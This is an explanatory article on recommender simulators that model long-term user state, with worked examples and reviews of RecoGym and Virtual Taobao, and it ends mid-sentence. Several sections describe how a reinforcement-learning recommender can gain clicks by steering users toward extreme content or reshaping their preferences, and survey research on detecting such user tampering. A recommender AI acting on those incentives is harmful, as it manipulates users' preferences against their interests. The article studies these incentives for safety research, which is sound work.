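# Recommender system simulators that model long-term user state, and whether they can reveal incentives to manipulate users

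## What is a recommender simulator, and what is a user's long-term state?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person, as on video sites, shops, music services and social networks. A recommender simulator is a program that replaces real people with artificial users, who look over the recommendations, click or pass, run out of time, and return the next day or stay away. In some simulators, the users' tastes also change over time. Developers use simulators to train and compare recommenders without testing every idea on the public. AI safety researchers use them to study whether recommenders change their users. A recommender rewarded for clicks could get more of them by learning what people like or by changing people so that they click more, and the two are hard to tell apart with real users. In a simulator, each user's tastes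 are stored as numbers, so an experimenter can compare them before and after the recommendations.

### What a recommender optimises

A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to pick what to show a user, given what it has observed of that user so far. On large platforms, the policy usually ranks items by how the user will probably respond. Twitter's published formula for its feed multiplied the predicted probability of each action a user might take by a weight and added up the results, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. The code that its successor, X, released in January 2026 also ranks items by predicted engagement probabilities, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time or return visits.

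A policy that maximises the immediate response and ignores later effects is myopic. Most practical recommenders were myopic when Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, proposed a method that accounts for later effects and tested it on YouTube. Platforms have since put more weight on retention, meaning whether and how soon a user comes back after ending a session. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe this shift from inside Pinterest. They explain that retention is difficult to optimise because return visits are sparse, come late, and are hard to attribute to a particular recommendation made days before.

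### Why records of past behaviour are not enough

Platforms log what they showed and what people did, and the easiest way to test a new policy is to check it against those logs. But a log records responses only to the items that the old policy showed, which are a tiny share of those it could have shown. One dataset from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, used in *PI2I* (2026), has 705,699 users, about 20.4 million items and 130.8 million interactions, or about one interaction for every 110,000 possible pairs of user and item. The gaps aren't random, because the old recommender favoured some items, popular items crowd out the rest, and people seek out what they expect to like. A missing interaction may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it.

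In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) measured how much this matters by ranking 97 model configurations in two ways. They used the usual log-based tests, which score models against MovieLens film ratings held back from training, and then a much denser set of judgments collected from 51 users. The highest agreement between any log-based ranking and the dense-judgment ranking was a Kendall's tau of 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the two methods then agreed on which of two models was better about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Two of the best models by the dense judgments ranked only 38th and 40th in the log-based test that agreed best overall.

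Statistics offers a partial remedy, off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a new policy from data gathered under an old one. In its basic form each logged reward $R_i$ gets a weight, the probability that the new policy $\pi_t$ would have shown the item $A_i$ in context $X_i$ divided by the probability that the old policy $\pi_l$ did so:

$$\hat V(\pi_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_t(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_l(A_i\mid X_i)}\,R_i$$

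If the old policy showed an item 1 percent of the time and the new one would show it 50 percent of the time, every logged click on it counts fifty times. An item that the old policy never showed contributes nothing, however often the new policy would pick it. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how often the old policy showed the items the new one would pick. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that recommends the ten best. A thousand observations from an old policy concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that chose items uniformly at random. That simulation covered the easier case of a single recommendation with an immediate reward. Over a sequence of recommendations, the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as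 the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the whole session gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such sessions can dominate the estimate.

Even a record of every user's response to every item would not show how users would respond to a different sequence of recommendations. *KuaiRec* (2022), a dataset from the short-video platform Kuaishou, comes closest to such a record, since almost all of its 1,411 users saw almost all of its 3,327 videos. A researcher can use it to check whether a given person watched a given cooking video to the end, but not how that person would have responded after a month of only cooking videos, because nobody was shown that. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) add in *RecSim* that logs omit many of the factors behind users' choices, which makes it even harder to predict the long-run effects of an unfamiliar policy.

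Live experiments avoid these problems by exposing real users to the new policy. Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini (2021), of the travel site Booking.com, call them the gold standard for measuring effects in *Simulations in Recommender Systems*, but a company can run only a few at once, each may be costly, and the experimenter cannot set the users' preferences. A simulator offers that control but is less realistic. In *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*, Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) cite a count in which about 27 percent of recommender papers at leading conferences between 2017 and 2021 used or discussed synthetic data and simulation.

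### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

The usual method for training a recommender to look ahead is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Long-Term User Behavior Prediction in Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2025) describes recommendation in these terms in the standard way. The state is the user's situation at a given moment, the action is what the recommender shows, the transition probability is the chance that the action leads to a particular next state, and the reward is a number the recommender receives, typically a measure of engagement.

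In most applications the action is a slate, the list of items shown to a user at one step. The number of possible slates grows quickly with the number of candidates. Even ignoring order, there are 120 possible slates of three items from ten candidates, and about 166 million from a thousand. The user may also pick nothing, and the learning program then has to work out which item was responsible.

A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how far ahead the recommender looks. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so $\gamma = 0$ gives a myopic policy, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ a click a hundred steps away still counts for 37 percent of its value. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that the relevant horizon can be very long. In live experiments, the quality and quantity of advertisements slowly changed how users responded to them over months,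 and engagement showed similarly slow, lasting changes after YouTube diversified its recommendations. The gains from planning ahead on real platforms have been modest so far. In the live YouTube tests collected in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), watch time changed by less than one percent, though these tests altered one component of an already strong system.

The other difficulty is partial observability. The recommender records clicks and skips but cannot directly observe interest, mood or fatigue. These unobserved parts of the user state are called the latent state, and a policy has to infer them from noisy behaviour. For example, someone may turn off a song because it was a bad choice or because the doorbell rang.

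### One step of the loop

RecSim, the platform that Ie, Hsu and colleagues built at Google, runs in a cycle that also describes most other simulators. At each step, the simulator draws a set of candidate items and sends them to the recommender with the observable part of the user state. The recommender returns a slate of items. The simulated user then picks one item or none, with probabilities that can depend on the whole state, including the latent part. If the user picks an item, further responses may follow, such as a rating or watch time, and these can depend on qualities of the item that are revealed only after the choice. Finally, the simulator updates the user state, sends the observations to the recommender, and starts again.

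Ie, Jain and colleagues ran this cycle with ten candidate items and slates of three. Each user began a session with 200 units of time. Watching an item used four units, adjusted for the item's quality, and passing over a whole slate used half a unit. After each item watched, the user's interest in its topic moved slightly up or down. The session ended when the time ran out.

Ie and colleagues write the probability of a whole session as a product of such steps:

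$$p(o_{1:N},c_{1:N},A_{1:N})=\sum_{z_0,\dots,z_N} p(z_0)\,p(A_0)\,p(c_0\mid A_0,z_0)\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(o_t\mid z_t)\;p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},A_t,c_t)\;p(c_t\mid A_t,z_{t-1})\;p(A_t\mid D_t,H_{t-1})\;p(D_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the user state after step $t$, $D_t$ the set of candidates, $A_t$ the slate, $c_t$ the user's choice, $o_t$ what the recommender observes of the user, and $H_{t-1}$ the history of everything observable up to the previous step. The factors inside the product, read from right to left, follow the order of events. The first is the distribution of candidates, $p(D_t)$. The policy, $p(A_t\mid D_t,H_{t-1})$, selects a slate based on the candidates and history. It does not depend on $z$ because the recommender cannot observe the latent state directly. The choice model, $p(c_t\mid A_t,z_{t-1})$, gives the probability that the user picks each item on the slate, or none. The transition model,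 $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},A_t,c_t)$, describes how the user changes as a result. The observation model, $p(o_t\mid z_t)$, determines how much the recommender can learn about the new state. The sum in front is over every path the hidden state could have taken.

The transition model matters most for the question of manipulation. If a user's tastes at step $t$ depend only on their tastes at step $t-1$, the tastes may drift, but recommendations cannot cause the drift. Induced preference change, meaning change caused by what the recommender showed, requires that $A_t$ or $c_t$ affect the part of $z_t$ that represents tastes. RecSim also permits an empty transition model, under which the user never changes, so an incentive to change tastes cannot appear, whatever the reward.

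### How a simulated user chooses

The most common choice model is the multinomial logit. Each item $j$ on the slate has a utility $u_j$ for the user, often a measure of how well its topic matches the user's interests, and

$$P(j\mid A)=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{\ell\in A}e^{u_\ell}}$$

To allow for users who pick nothing, modellers add an imaginary null item to every slate. Take a slate of three with made-up utilities, and suppose that later the user's interest in chess grows, so that the chess lesson's utility rises from −0.5 to 0.5:

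| Option | Utility $u$ | $e^{u}$ | Probability | Probability once chess is at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 1.0 | 2.72 | 49% | 41% |
| News clip | 0.2 | 1.22 | 22% | 19% |
| Chess lesson | −0.5 | 0.61 | 11% | 25% |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 18% | 15% |

The four exponentials in the third column add up to 5.55, and each option's probability is its exponential divided by that total. After the change, the user clicks on something in the same slate 85 percent of the time instead of 82. A recommender rewarded for clicks would gain by causing this change, though whether it would learn to do so depends on further conditions.

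The logit rule is known to handle similar items poorly. It makes cooking 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as news whatever else is on the slate, so adding a second, nearly identical cooking video would reduce clicks on the news, the chess and the first cooking video by the same proportion. With real viewers, the second video would take clicks mostly from the first. The rule also ignores an item's position. Cascade models, the main alternative, account for position by having the user scan the list from the top and stop at the first item that appeals.

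### What the user state contains

The user state is everything in the simulator that determines how a user will behave now and later, and the term covers several different things. Tastes are the user's lasting preferences for kinds of items, which Ie, Jain and colleagues store as one number per topic, from −1 for no interest to 1 for full interest. Satisfaction reflects how well recommendations have turned out, and it can make the user engage more or stay longer. Boredom is a temporary loss of interest after too much of the same thing. Remaining time is how long the user has left in the session. It is central to the model in *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025), where the recommender must choose slates that fit the time a user has.

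A user's readiness to return determines what happens between sessions, and a real platform can only estimate it. Wang and colleagues studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They tried to predict from a single day's behaviour which users would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 percent were. The prediction model scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good enough to help identify promising signals, but it leaves most of what makes users become more active unexplained.

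Of these variables, only tastes count as preferences in the sections that follow. A viewer who closes the app because the evening is over, or because the last three videos were poor, still likes the same things as before. Boredom is harder to distinguish from a change in taste, since on any one evening a user who is tired of football and a user who has lost interest in it will both click on it less. But boredom wears off after a break from the subject, while a changed taste stays. A policy can exploit the other variables too, for instance by prolonging a session in a way that lowers the user's satisfaction. That may well be bad for the user, but it is a different harm from changing what the user wants.

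### Hand-written and log-fitted simulators

There are two ways to supply the choice and transition models. In a hand-written simulator, the researcher writes the equations and sets the numbers. RecSim's examples are of this type. Its developers wanted stylised users that reproduce one aspect of behaviour at a time, and did not expect anyone to deploy a policy trained on them. Such a simulator can include taste change simply because the researcher wrote it in. Its results show what follows if people behave as the equations assume, but they aren't evidence that people do.

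A log-fitted simulator learns its user model from records of real users. Virtual Taobao, for example, trained a neural network to produce artificial shoppers resembling those in the site's data. Such models are usually tested statistically. The tutorial *RecSim NG Dealing With Uncertainty* calls a simulation plausible if its events occur with relative frequencies similar to those in real data. But any gaps in the log also affect the simulator. Bernardi and colleagues warn that PyRecGym and MARS-Gym, which draw their users' responses from recorded data, are biased towards whatever was shown by the recommender in use when the data was recorded. *KuaiRec*, which had complete data to check against, reports that the ranking of recommendation methods changed with the density and bias of the data, and that filling in missing responses with estimates corrected this only in some cases. A transition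 model is harder to fit, because the log must contain enough variety in what users saw over weeks or months to separate the recommender's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

The two approaches can be combined. With RecSim NG, a researcher can write down the structure of a user model, including latent variables, and estimate its parameters from behavioural data (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021).

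The most frequently mentioned platforms are RecoGym (2018), Virtual Taobao and RecSim (both 2019), RecSim NG and T-RECS (both 2021) and KuaiSim (2023). *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) still lists RecoGym and RecSim NG among the environments that researchers have tested and used. In a newer group of simulators, a language model with a written profile and a memory simulates the user. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) names Agent4Rec, RecAgent and RecoWorld as examples.

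## What must a simulator contain to reveal an incentive to change users' preferences?

If a recommender trained in a simulator leaves its users' tastes alone, there are two possible reasons. Changing them may not have paid, or the simulator may have given the recommender no way to change them. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to check the simulator for five things:

1. Preferences can change during the simulation.
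2. What the recommender shows affects how they change.
3. Some preferences yield more reward than others.
4. The learner's reward covers the time after the change as well as the time before it.
5. There is a yardstick other than engagement by which the experimenter can call the change unwanted.

An incentive to change preferences needs the first four, and it appears once the recommender gains more from the change than it loses by causing it. The incentive does not depend on the yardstick, but without one, a recommender that acts on the incentive looks successful because engagement goes up.

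The first four conditions restate, in terms of a simulator's parts, a criterion from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). The paper proved it for decision problems drawn as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A recommender can have an incentive to control a user's opinions only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through those opinions, to its reward. The opinions the user held before the first recommendation don't meet this criterion. They affect clicks, so control over them would be valuable, but no recommendation can change them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents the same idea as a two-part test. The recommender must be able to change the user's opinions, and the change must raise its expected reward.

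A diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. For that one needs numbers.

### A worked example

In an example with invented probabilities, a simulated user starts out neutral, and a recommender shows one item at a time, either neutral or extreme. A neutral user clicks a neutral item with probability 0.5 and an extreme item with probability 0.3. Each extreme item shown, clicked or not, converts the user with probability 0.2. A converted user clicks extreme items with probability 0.8, still clicks neutral ones with probability 0.5, and never reverts. The recommender receives one point per click and has access to all these probabilities and to whether the user has converted.

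The best policy follows from backward induction, which means solving the last step first and working back. A converted user with $k$ steps left is worth $0.8k$ clicks, since the recommender will show only extreme items from then on. If $V_k$ is the value of a neutral user with $k$ steps left, and $V_0=0$, then

$$V_k=\max\{\,0.5+V_{k-1},\;\; 0.3+0.2\times 0.8(k-1)+0.8\,V_{k-1}\,\}$$

The first option is to show the neutral item. The second is to show the extreme item, which yields 0.3 clicks now and converts the user with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the user stays neutral.

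| Steps left | Expected clicks if the neutral item comes first | Expected clicks if the extreme item comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 3.04 | 3.13 |

With four steps left, the planner shows a neutral user the neutral item, which yields 2.00 expected clicks against 1.98 for an extreme item. With five left, it shows an extreme item to try to convert the user, which yields 2.54 against 2.50 for the neutral item. Showing an extreme item loses 0.2 expected clicks at that step but has a 0.2 chance of adding 0.3 clicks at every later step, an expected gain of 0.06 per step. Over three later steps the gain totals 0.18, which is less than the initial loss, and over four it totals 0.24, which is more.

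In a ten-step session, the planner shows a neutral user extreme items for up to six steps, then stops if the user has not converted. This converts about 74 percent of users and yields 5.84 expected clicks, compared with 5.00 from showing only neutral items.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study users who have two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. They prove that if the recommender can average more reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. In one of their examples, exposing a man to conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 the first time and 100 every time after that, so the total reward is positive from the third step.

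The planner benefits from seeing whether a user has converted, but in many simulators tastes are part of the latent state. A recommender that always showed extreme items, without observing whether they had worked, would need seven steps to beat neutral items (3.62 clicks against 3.50). So a simulator with short sessions and well-hidden tastes may meet the first four conditions and still give the recommender no way to gain clicks by changing users' tastes.

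### Taking the conditions away

The next table keeps the session at ten steps and removes one of the first four conditions at a time.

| Version of the example | Item for a neutral user | Users converted by the end | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | Extreme, until four steps are left | 74% | 5.84 |
| Preferences cannot change | Neutral | 0% | 5.00 |
| Preferences change regardless of the item | Neutral | 89% | 6.66 |
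| Converted users click extreme items with probability 0.5 | Neutral | 0% | 5.00 |
| Only the current click counts | Neutral | 0% | 5.00 |

When simulated users' preferences cannot change, recommending an extreme item loses 0.2 clicks and brings no later gain. If the recommender avoids extreme items in such a simulator, that is no evidence of how it would treat people, whose preferences do change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects psychological findings on these changes: priorities shift with age, hunger alters what people find desirable, and people often come to value an option more after choosing it. Assuming fixed preferences may be reasonable for a ten-minute session, but hardly for a year of use.

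The third row is the most likely to mislead. Here the user converts with probability 0.2 at every step, whatever the recommender shows. Extreme items still get 0.2 fewer clicks from a neutral user and no longer affect the chance of conversion, so the planner serves them only after the user has converted. More users convert than in the original example, and clicks are higher, but the recommender caused none of the change. An experimenter who compared tastes before and after would wrongly infer manipulation.

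The change in the third row is drift, not change caused by the recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preferences uninfluenceable when they evolve the same way under every policy, as they do in a simulator where users' interests drift at random. Such a simulator can test whether a recommender keeps up with users' changing interests, but not whether the recommender would change those interests. A practical check is to run two very different policies on the same simulated users and compare the resulting distributions of their preferences.

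If converted users are no more rewarding than neutral ones, the planner has no incentive to convert anyone, but a small difference can be enough. Suppose a converted user clicks extreme items with probability $r$. Conversion is then worthwhile when $(r-0.5)(k-1)>1$, so at $r=0.6$ it needs twelve steps instead of five to become worthwhile. There are several reasons to expect some difference on real platforms. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, mention that there may be more content to serve some preferences than others, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. A simulator in which every taste is equally strong and equally well supplied leaves out these differences, perhaps only because its developers found symmetry convenient.

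The same condition suggests a remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. In the example, the reward for every extreme item would then be 0.3, before and after conversion, and the planner would never show one. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked with their original preferences. A model trained on clicks that earlier recommendations had already influenced would bring the incentive back.

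Finally, a policy that counts only the current click always shows a neutral user the neutral item, because its click probability is 0.5 rather than 0.3. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ gives future clicks more weight. In a session with no end, converting the user yields a higher discounted total of clicks once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.77. Whether a simulator produces the incentive can therefore depend as much on the discount factor used in training as on the simulated user.

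### Satisfaction and habit

In many simulators, recommendations affect how satisfied users are, how long they stay or how soon they return, but not their tastes. A planner can still gain by influencing these outcomes, and its behaviour can look just like an attempt to change users' tastes.

The arithmetic is the same if the extreme item in the example is replaced with a long documentary. A new user clicks a documentary with probability 0.3. Each documentary shown has a 0.2 chance of leaving the user so pleased with the service that they click everything more often from then on, neutral items with probability 0.8 and documentaries with probability 0.6. The planner gives up some early clicks by showing documentaries to a user who is not yet satisfied whenever at least five steps remain, and it earns an average of 5.84 clicks over ten steps. But the user prefers neutral items to documentaries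 throughout, and the planner shows neutral items once the user is satisfied. The rewards are the same in both simulations, so we can't conclude that a planner changes users' tastes just because it beats a myopic policy.

The two incentives also call for different judgments. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) build a recommender that has no incentive to change users' preferences but is still free to build their loyalty. They assume that earning loyalty through good service is legitimate. That assumption won't hold for every habit, since a service can also bring people back by making it hard to stop.

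A recommender can also change which people use the platform. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between altering a given user's interests and altering the mix of users, for instance when inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderate ones away. The average taste on the platform then becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind. A simulator that lets users leave can produce this effect even when each user's tastes are fixed, so an experimenter has to follow individual users and not just the average.

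### Tastes can shift without an incentive

A recommender can also change users' tastes without taking into account any gain from doing so. If the neutral user's probability of clicking an extreme item is raised from 0.3 to 0.55, a myopic policy shows extreme items from the start, because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and after ten steps it has converted 89 percent of users. Because the policy does not plan ahead, it would show the same items to users who could not be converted.

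Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found the same in a larger simulation. The simulated user's interest in an item rose by a small, item-specific step after a click and fell by that step otherwise. One recommender knew the user's current interests and showed the five items that interested them most. Over 5,000 steps, it pushed interests away from their starting point faster than two standard trial-and-error algorithms did. Only a recommender that picked the items with the most strongly self-reinforcing interest, and so maximised long-run clicks, was faster. Even random recommendations moved interests, though slowly. The total shift in such a simulation reveals little about incentives, because the update rule guarantees some shift under any policy. The extra shift under the recommender that maximises long-run clicks is more informative.

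Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to change preferences from a simulated recommender. Users' preferences still drifted, though less, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues (2022), a myopic recommender drew users' preferences towards the same point as one trained by reinforcement learning, but less strongly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose separating the two cases by training the same learner twice, once in the ordinary simulator and once in a copy where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If the resulting policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the learner in the ordinary simulator is exploiting its influence. In the original ten-step example, the policies differ because the planner opens with an extreme item in one simulator and a neutral item in the other. The myopic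 policy with the 0.55 probability passes the test because it acts the same way in both. But the test can miss an incentive. A planner facing the user from the 0.55 example would also show extreme items in both simulators, even though it benefits from changing the user's preferences in the ordinary one.

Researchers disagree about whether "incentive" should cover side effects. Carroll and colleagues (2024) include them, applying the word whenever every optimal policy changes the course of the user's preferences. In one of their examples, a myopic recommender serves clickbait to get immediate clicks and leaves users disillusioned. A recommender with a longer horizon avoids clickbait because disillusioned users eventually click less. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects. The broader definition has the advantage of covering unintended harm, but the narrower one is more useful for studying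 manipulation because it applies only when the recommender gains from the preference change itself.

An incentive may exist even if users' preferences don't shift in the simulation. A learner may fail to find a strategy that loses clicks at first but gains more later. Krueger and colleagues show that the training set-up can hide an incentive from a learner or reveal it.

### A yardstick other than engagement

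In the ten-step example, converting users raises the score from 5.00 to 5.84 when the measure is clicks. If items are instead valued by the user's initial preferences, an extreme item is worth 0.3 even after conversion. The planner's session then scores 3.21, while the session of neutral items still scores 5.00. The planner's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but only the second gives a reason to object to it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) point out that a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would score well on the usual measures, provided the user stayed engaged.

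Original tastes are an imperfect standard because they count every change as bad, including changes people welcome. If the neutral item is a pop song and the extreme item is a jazz record, the same numbers describe someone who discovers jazz. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use similar pairs of stories to argue that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to determine which changes are bad. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, conclude that a recommender has to learn what people want their own preferences to be. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and so would welcome a recommender that brought about that change. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might then manipulate these higher-order preferences instead. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose comparing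 a change with "safe shifts" that the designer already trusts.

The simulator must separately represent each quantity that the experimenter's chosen measure requires. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) separately tracks a user's opinion, the user's benefit and the platform's benefit, and measures drift from the user's innate opinion. Hand-written simulators usually make this easy because they have a separate variable for tastes. A simulator fitted to logs may only predict clicks from past behaviour. Its users may respond differently after a run of extreme items, but if no variable represents taste, the experimenter cannot tell whether their tastes have changed, they have grown bored or they have come to trust the service more.

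## How do RecoGym, Virtual Taobao and RL4RS represent users, and can recommendations change them?

RecoGym, Virtual Taobao and RL4RS simulate users for training recommenders, but recommendations cannot change those users' tastes. Tastes change at random in RecoGym and stay fixed in Virtual Taobao and RL4RS. Training a policy in any of the three therefore cannot reveal an incentive to change preferences, even if that incentive is strong on a real platform. The developers built these simulators for other purposes, for which this limitation matters little.

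### RecoGym's shoppers

*RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator from the advertising company Criteo. The simulator covers the narrow recommendation problem of choosing which product to advertise to someone who has been browsing an online shop.

The simulated user alternates between two kinds of session. In an "organic" session, the user looks at products in the shop unprompted. In a "bandit" session, the user visits other websites, where the recommender shows one advertisement at a time and earns a reward for each click. The term "bandit" comes from a problem about slot machines, in which a gambler learns the payoff only of the machine they play, just as the recommender learns the response only to the advertisement it shows. In an example from the paper, a user views products 104, 52 and 71 and then leaves the shop. The user ignores an advertisement for product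 42, then clicks on one for product 52 and returns to the shop to view it again. When the user stops browsing altogether, the program creates a new user.

The recommender sees which products the user viewed in the shop and has to work out which advertisement will get a click. Rohde and colleagues connect the two with a formula:

$$\Phi_{u,a,t}=f(\Lambda_{u,a,t}+\epsilon_{u,a,t})$$

Here $\Lambda_{u,a,t}$ is the log odds that user $u$ views product $a$ in the shop at time $t$, and $\Phi_{u,a,t}$ is the probability that the same user clicks on an advertisement for it. The function $f$ converts log odds to probabilities. It always increases, so it keeps the products in the same order, but the noise $\epsilon$, which averages zero, can change that order. Without noise, the product that the user is most likely to view is also the best one to advertise, so shopping records are enough to find it.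 With a lot of noise, someone may browse expensive watches for pleasure but click only on advertisements for socks, and the recommender has to learn this from responses to advertisements. According to *BLOB* (2020), a setting called "flips" in the released program controls how closely viewing and clicking agree.

The click probability can also fall as a user sees the same advertisement repeatedly, an effect known as ad fatigue. Rohde and colleagues let the experimenter set how much past exposure matters. Through fatigue, the recommender changes how the user responds to one advertisement, but not the user's tastes in products. Fatigue only lowers the click rate, so a recommender that plans ahead gains by avoiding it, for example by alternating products.

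Criteo built RecoGym to find out which learning methods make good use of shopping and advertising records together. A slide presentation from Criteo AI Lab (2019) advertised it as a way to run an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to competing recommenders, at home. Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019), in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, used it this way to compare six simple recommenders on 5,000 simulated users. The usual test, which hides a product the user viewed in the shop and checks whether the recommender can guess it, ranked the six very differently from the simulated A/B test. They recovered the A/B ranking by estimating each recommender's performance from logged responses to advertisements and ordering the recommenders by the upper ends of the estimates' confidence intervals.

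For such comparisons, the artificial users don't need to be accurate copies of people. Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021), most of them also from Criteo, compare this use of a simulator to a software test in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*. The experimenter checks that a learning method can discover the pattern in the artificial data, then retrains the method on real logs. A more ambitious use, which they consider too idealistic as it stands, is to have the simulator predict the reward of new recommendations accurately enough that a company can deploy the winning policy directly.

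### Random drift in RecoGym

The released code, reco-gym-v1, represents each user's tastes as a vector (a list of numbers) that changes in small random steps over time. The setting sigma_omega determines the size of these steps. A separate switch determines whether the vector also changes during advertising sessions or only while the user is shopping. The 2018 paper mentions neither setting.

*Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts RecoGym for tests of how learning programs cope with unfamiliar options, and writes the model out as equations. A user's vector $v$ has 16 numbers, drawn at the start from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each of the 10,000 products has a vector $c_i$ of the same length. After every step, in shopping and advertising sessions alike, the program replaces the user's vector with a random draw centred on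 the old one:

$$v\sim\mathcal N(v,\;\sigma_1\sigma_2 I),\qquad \sigma_1=0.1,\quad \sigma_2\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The equation has no term for the product that the recommender showed, so a user who sees a thousand advertisements for running shoes becomes, on average, no more interested in running than one who sees a thousand advertisements for saucepans.

The product does affect the click. Its probability depends on the match score $x=c_i\cdot v+\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is a constant for each product that the recommender cannot see:

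$$p_{\text{click}}=\sigma\big(14\,\sigma(2\,\sigma(0.3x)-2)-6\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ without a subscript is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A match score of 0 gives a click probability of about 10 percent, a score of 5 gives 43 percent, and no score gives more than 73 percent. As the user's vector drifts, a product that matched well may stop matching, so the recommender has to adjust its recommendations.

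How far tastes move depends heavily on the switch. The notebook *Running recogym for offline simulation and evaluation* sets sigma_omega to 0.05 and generates records for 2,000 users, who average about 22 shopping events and 80 advertisements each. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.05, each number in a user's vector typically ends up about 0.2 from where it started when the vector moves only during shopping, and about 0.5 when it also moves during advertising. Differences between users at the start are on the order of 1, so a change of 0.5 is substantial, but its size does not depend on what the advertisements show.

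There is one indirect route from recommendations to tastes. A click sends the user back to the shop, so if the vector moves only during shopping, more clicks mean more drift. To see whether a recommender could exploit this, let $p(a)$ be the probability of a click on product $a$. Let $W_1$ be the number of later clicks to expect if the user clicks now, and $W_0$ the number if the user doesn't. Leaving ad fatigue aside, an advertisement for $a$ is worth

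$$p(a)(1+W_1)+(1-p(a))W_0 \;=\; W_0+p(a)\,(1+W_1-W_0)$$

Neither $W_1$ nor $W_0$ depends on which product the recommender chose, because the product affects the user's future only through the click. Unless a click now leads to the loss of more than one later click, the best long-run choice is the product the user is most likely to click now. A recommender that knew the user's tastes would therefore act the same way whether or not it planned ahead. One that doesn't know them may give up a likely click to find out more about the user, but it gains by learning the user's tastes, not by changing them.

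Two policies with different click rates could therefore leave RecoGym's users with slightly different spreads of tastes, but neither could move users towards any particular kind of product.

Most recommenders in RecoGym don't plan ahead. According to the RecoGym website, they usually learn from the logs of another policy and then make recommendations without learning more. One example from Rohde and colleagues looks up the last product the user viewed and shows the advertisement with the highest click rate among users who had viewed the same product.

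### How Virtual Taobao learns its customers

Virtual Taobao simulates product search on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), from Nanjing University and Alibaba, used reinforcement learning to train the site's search engine on artificial customers, which they built from about 400 million records. Training on the live site would have taken a great many trials, losing sales and annoying customers.

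A customer arrives with a search request, and the engine ranks the matching products and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else. Its action is a vector that determines the ranking. This vector has 27 numbers in the version that Alibaba's researchers released.

To produce the customers, Shi and colleagues started from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial customers, complete with requests, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. An ordinary network of this kind mostly produced the commonest sorts of customer. Their modified version, GAN-SD (for "simulating distributions"), has a generator that maximises

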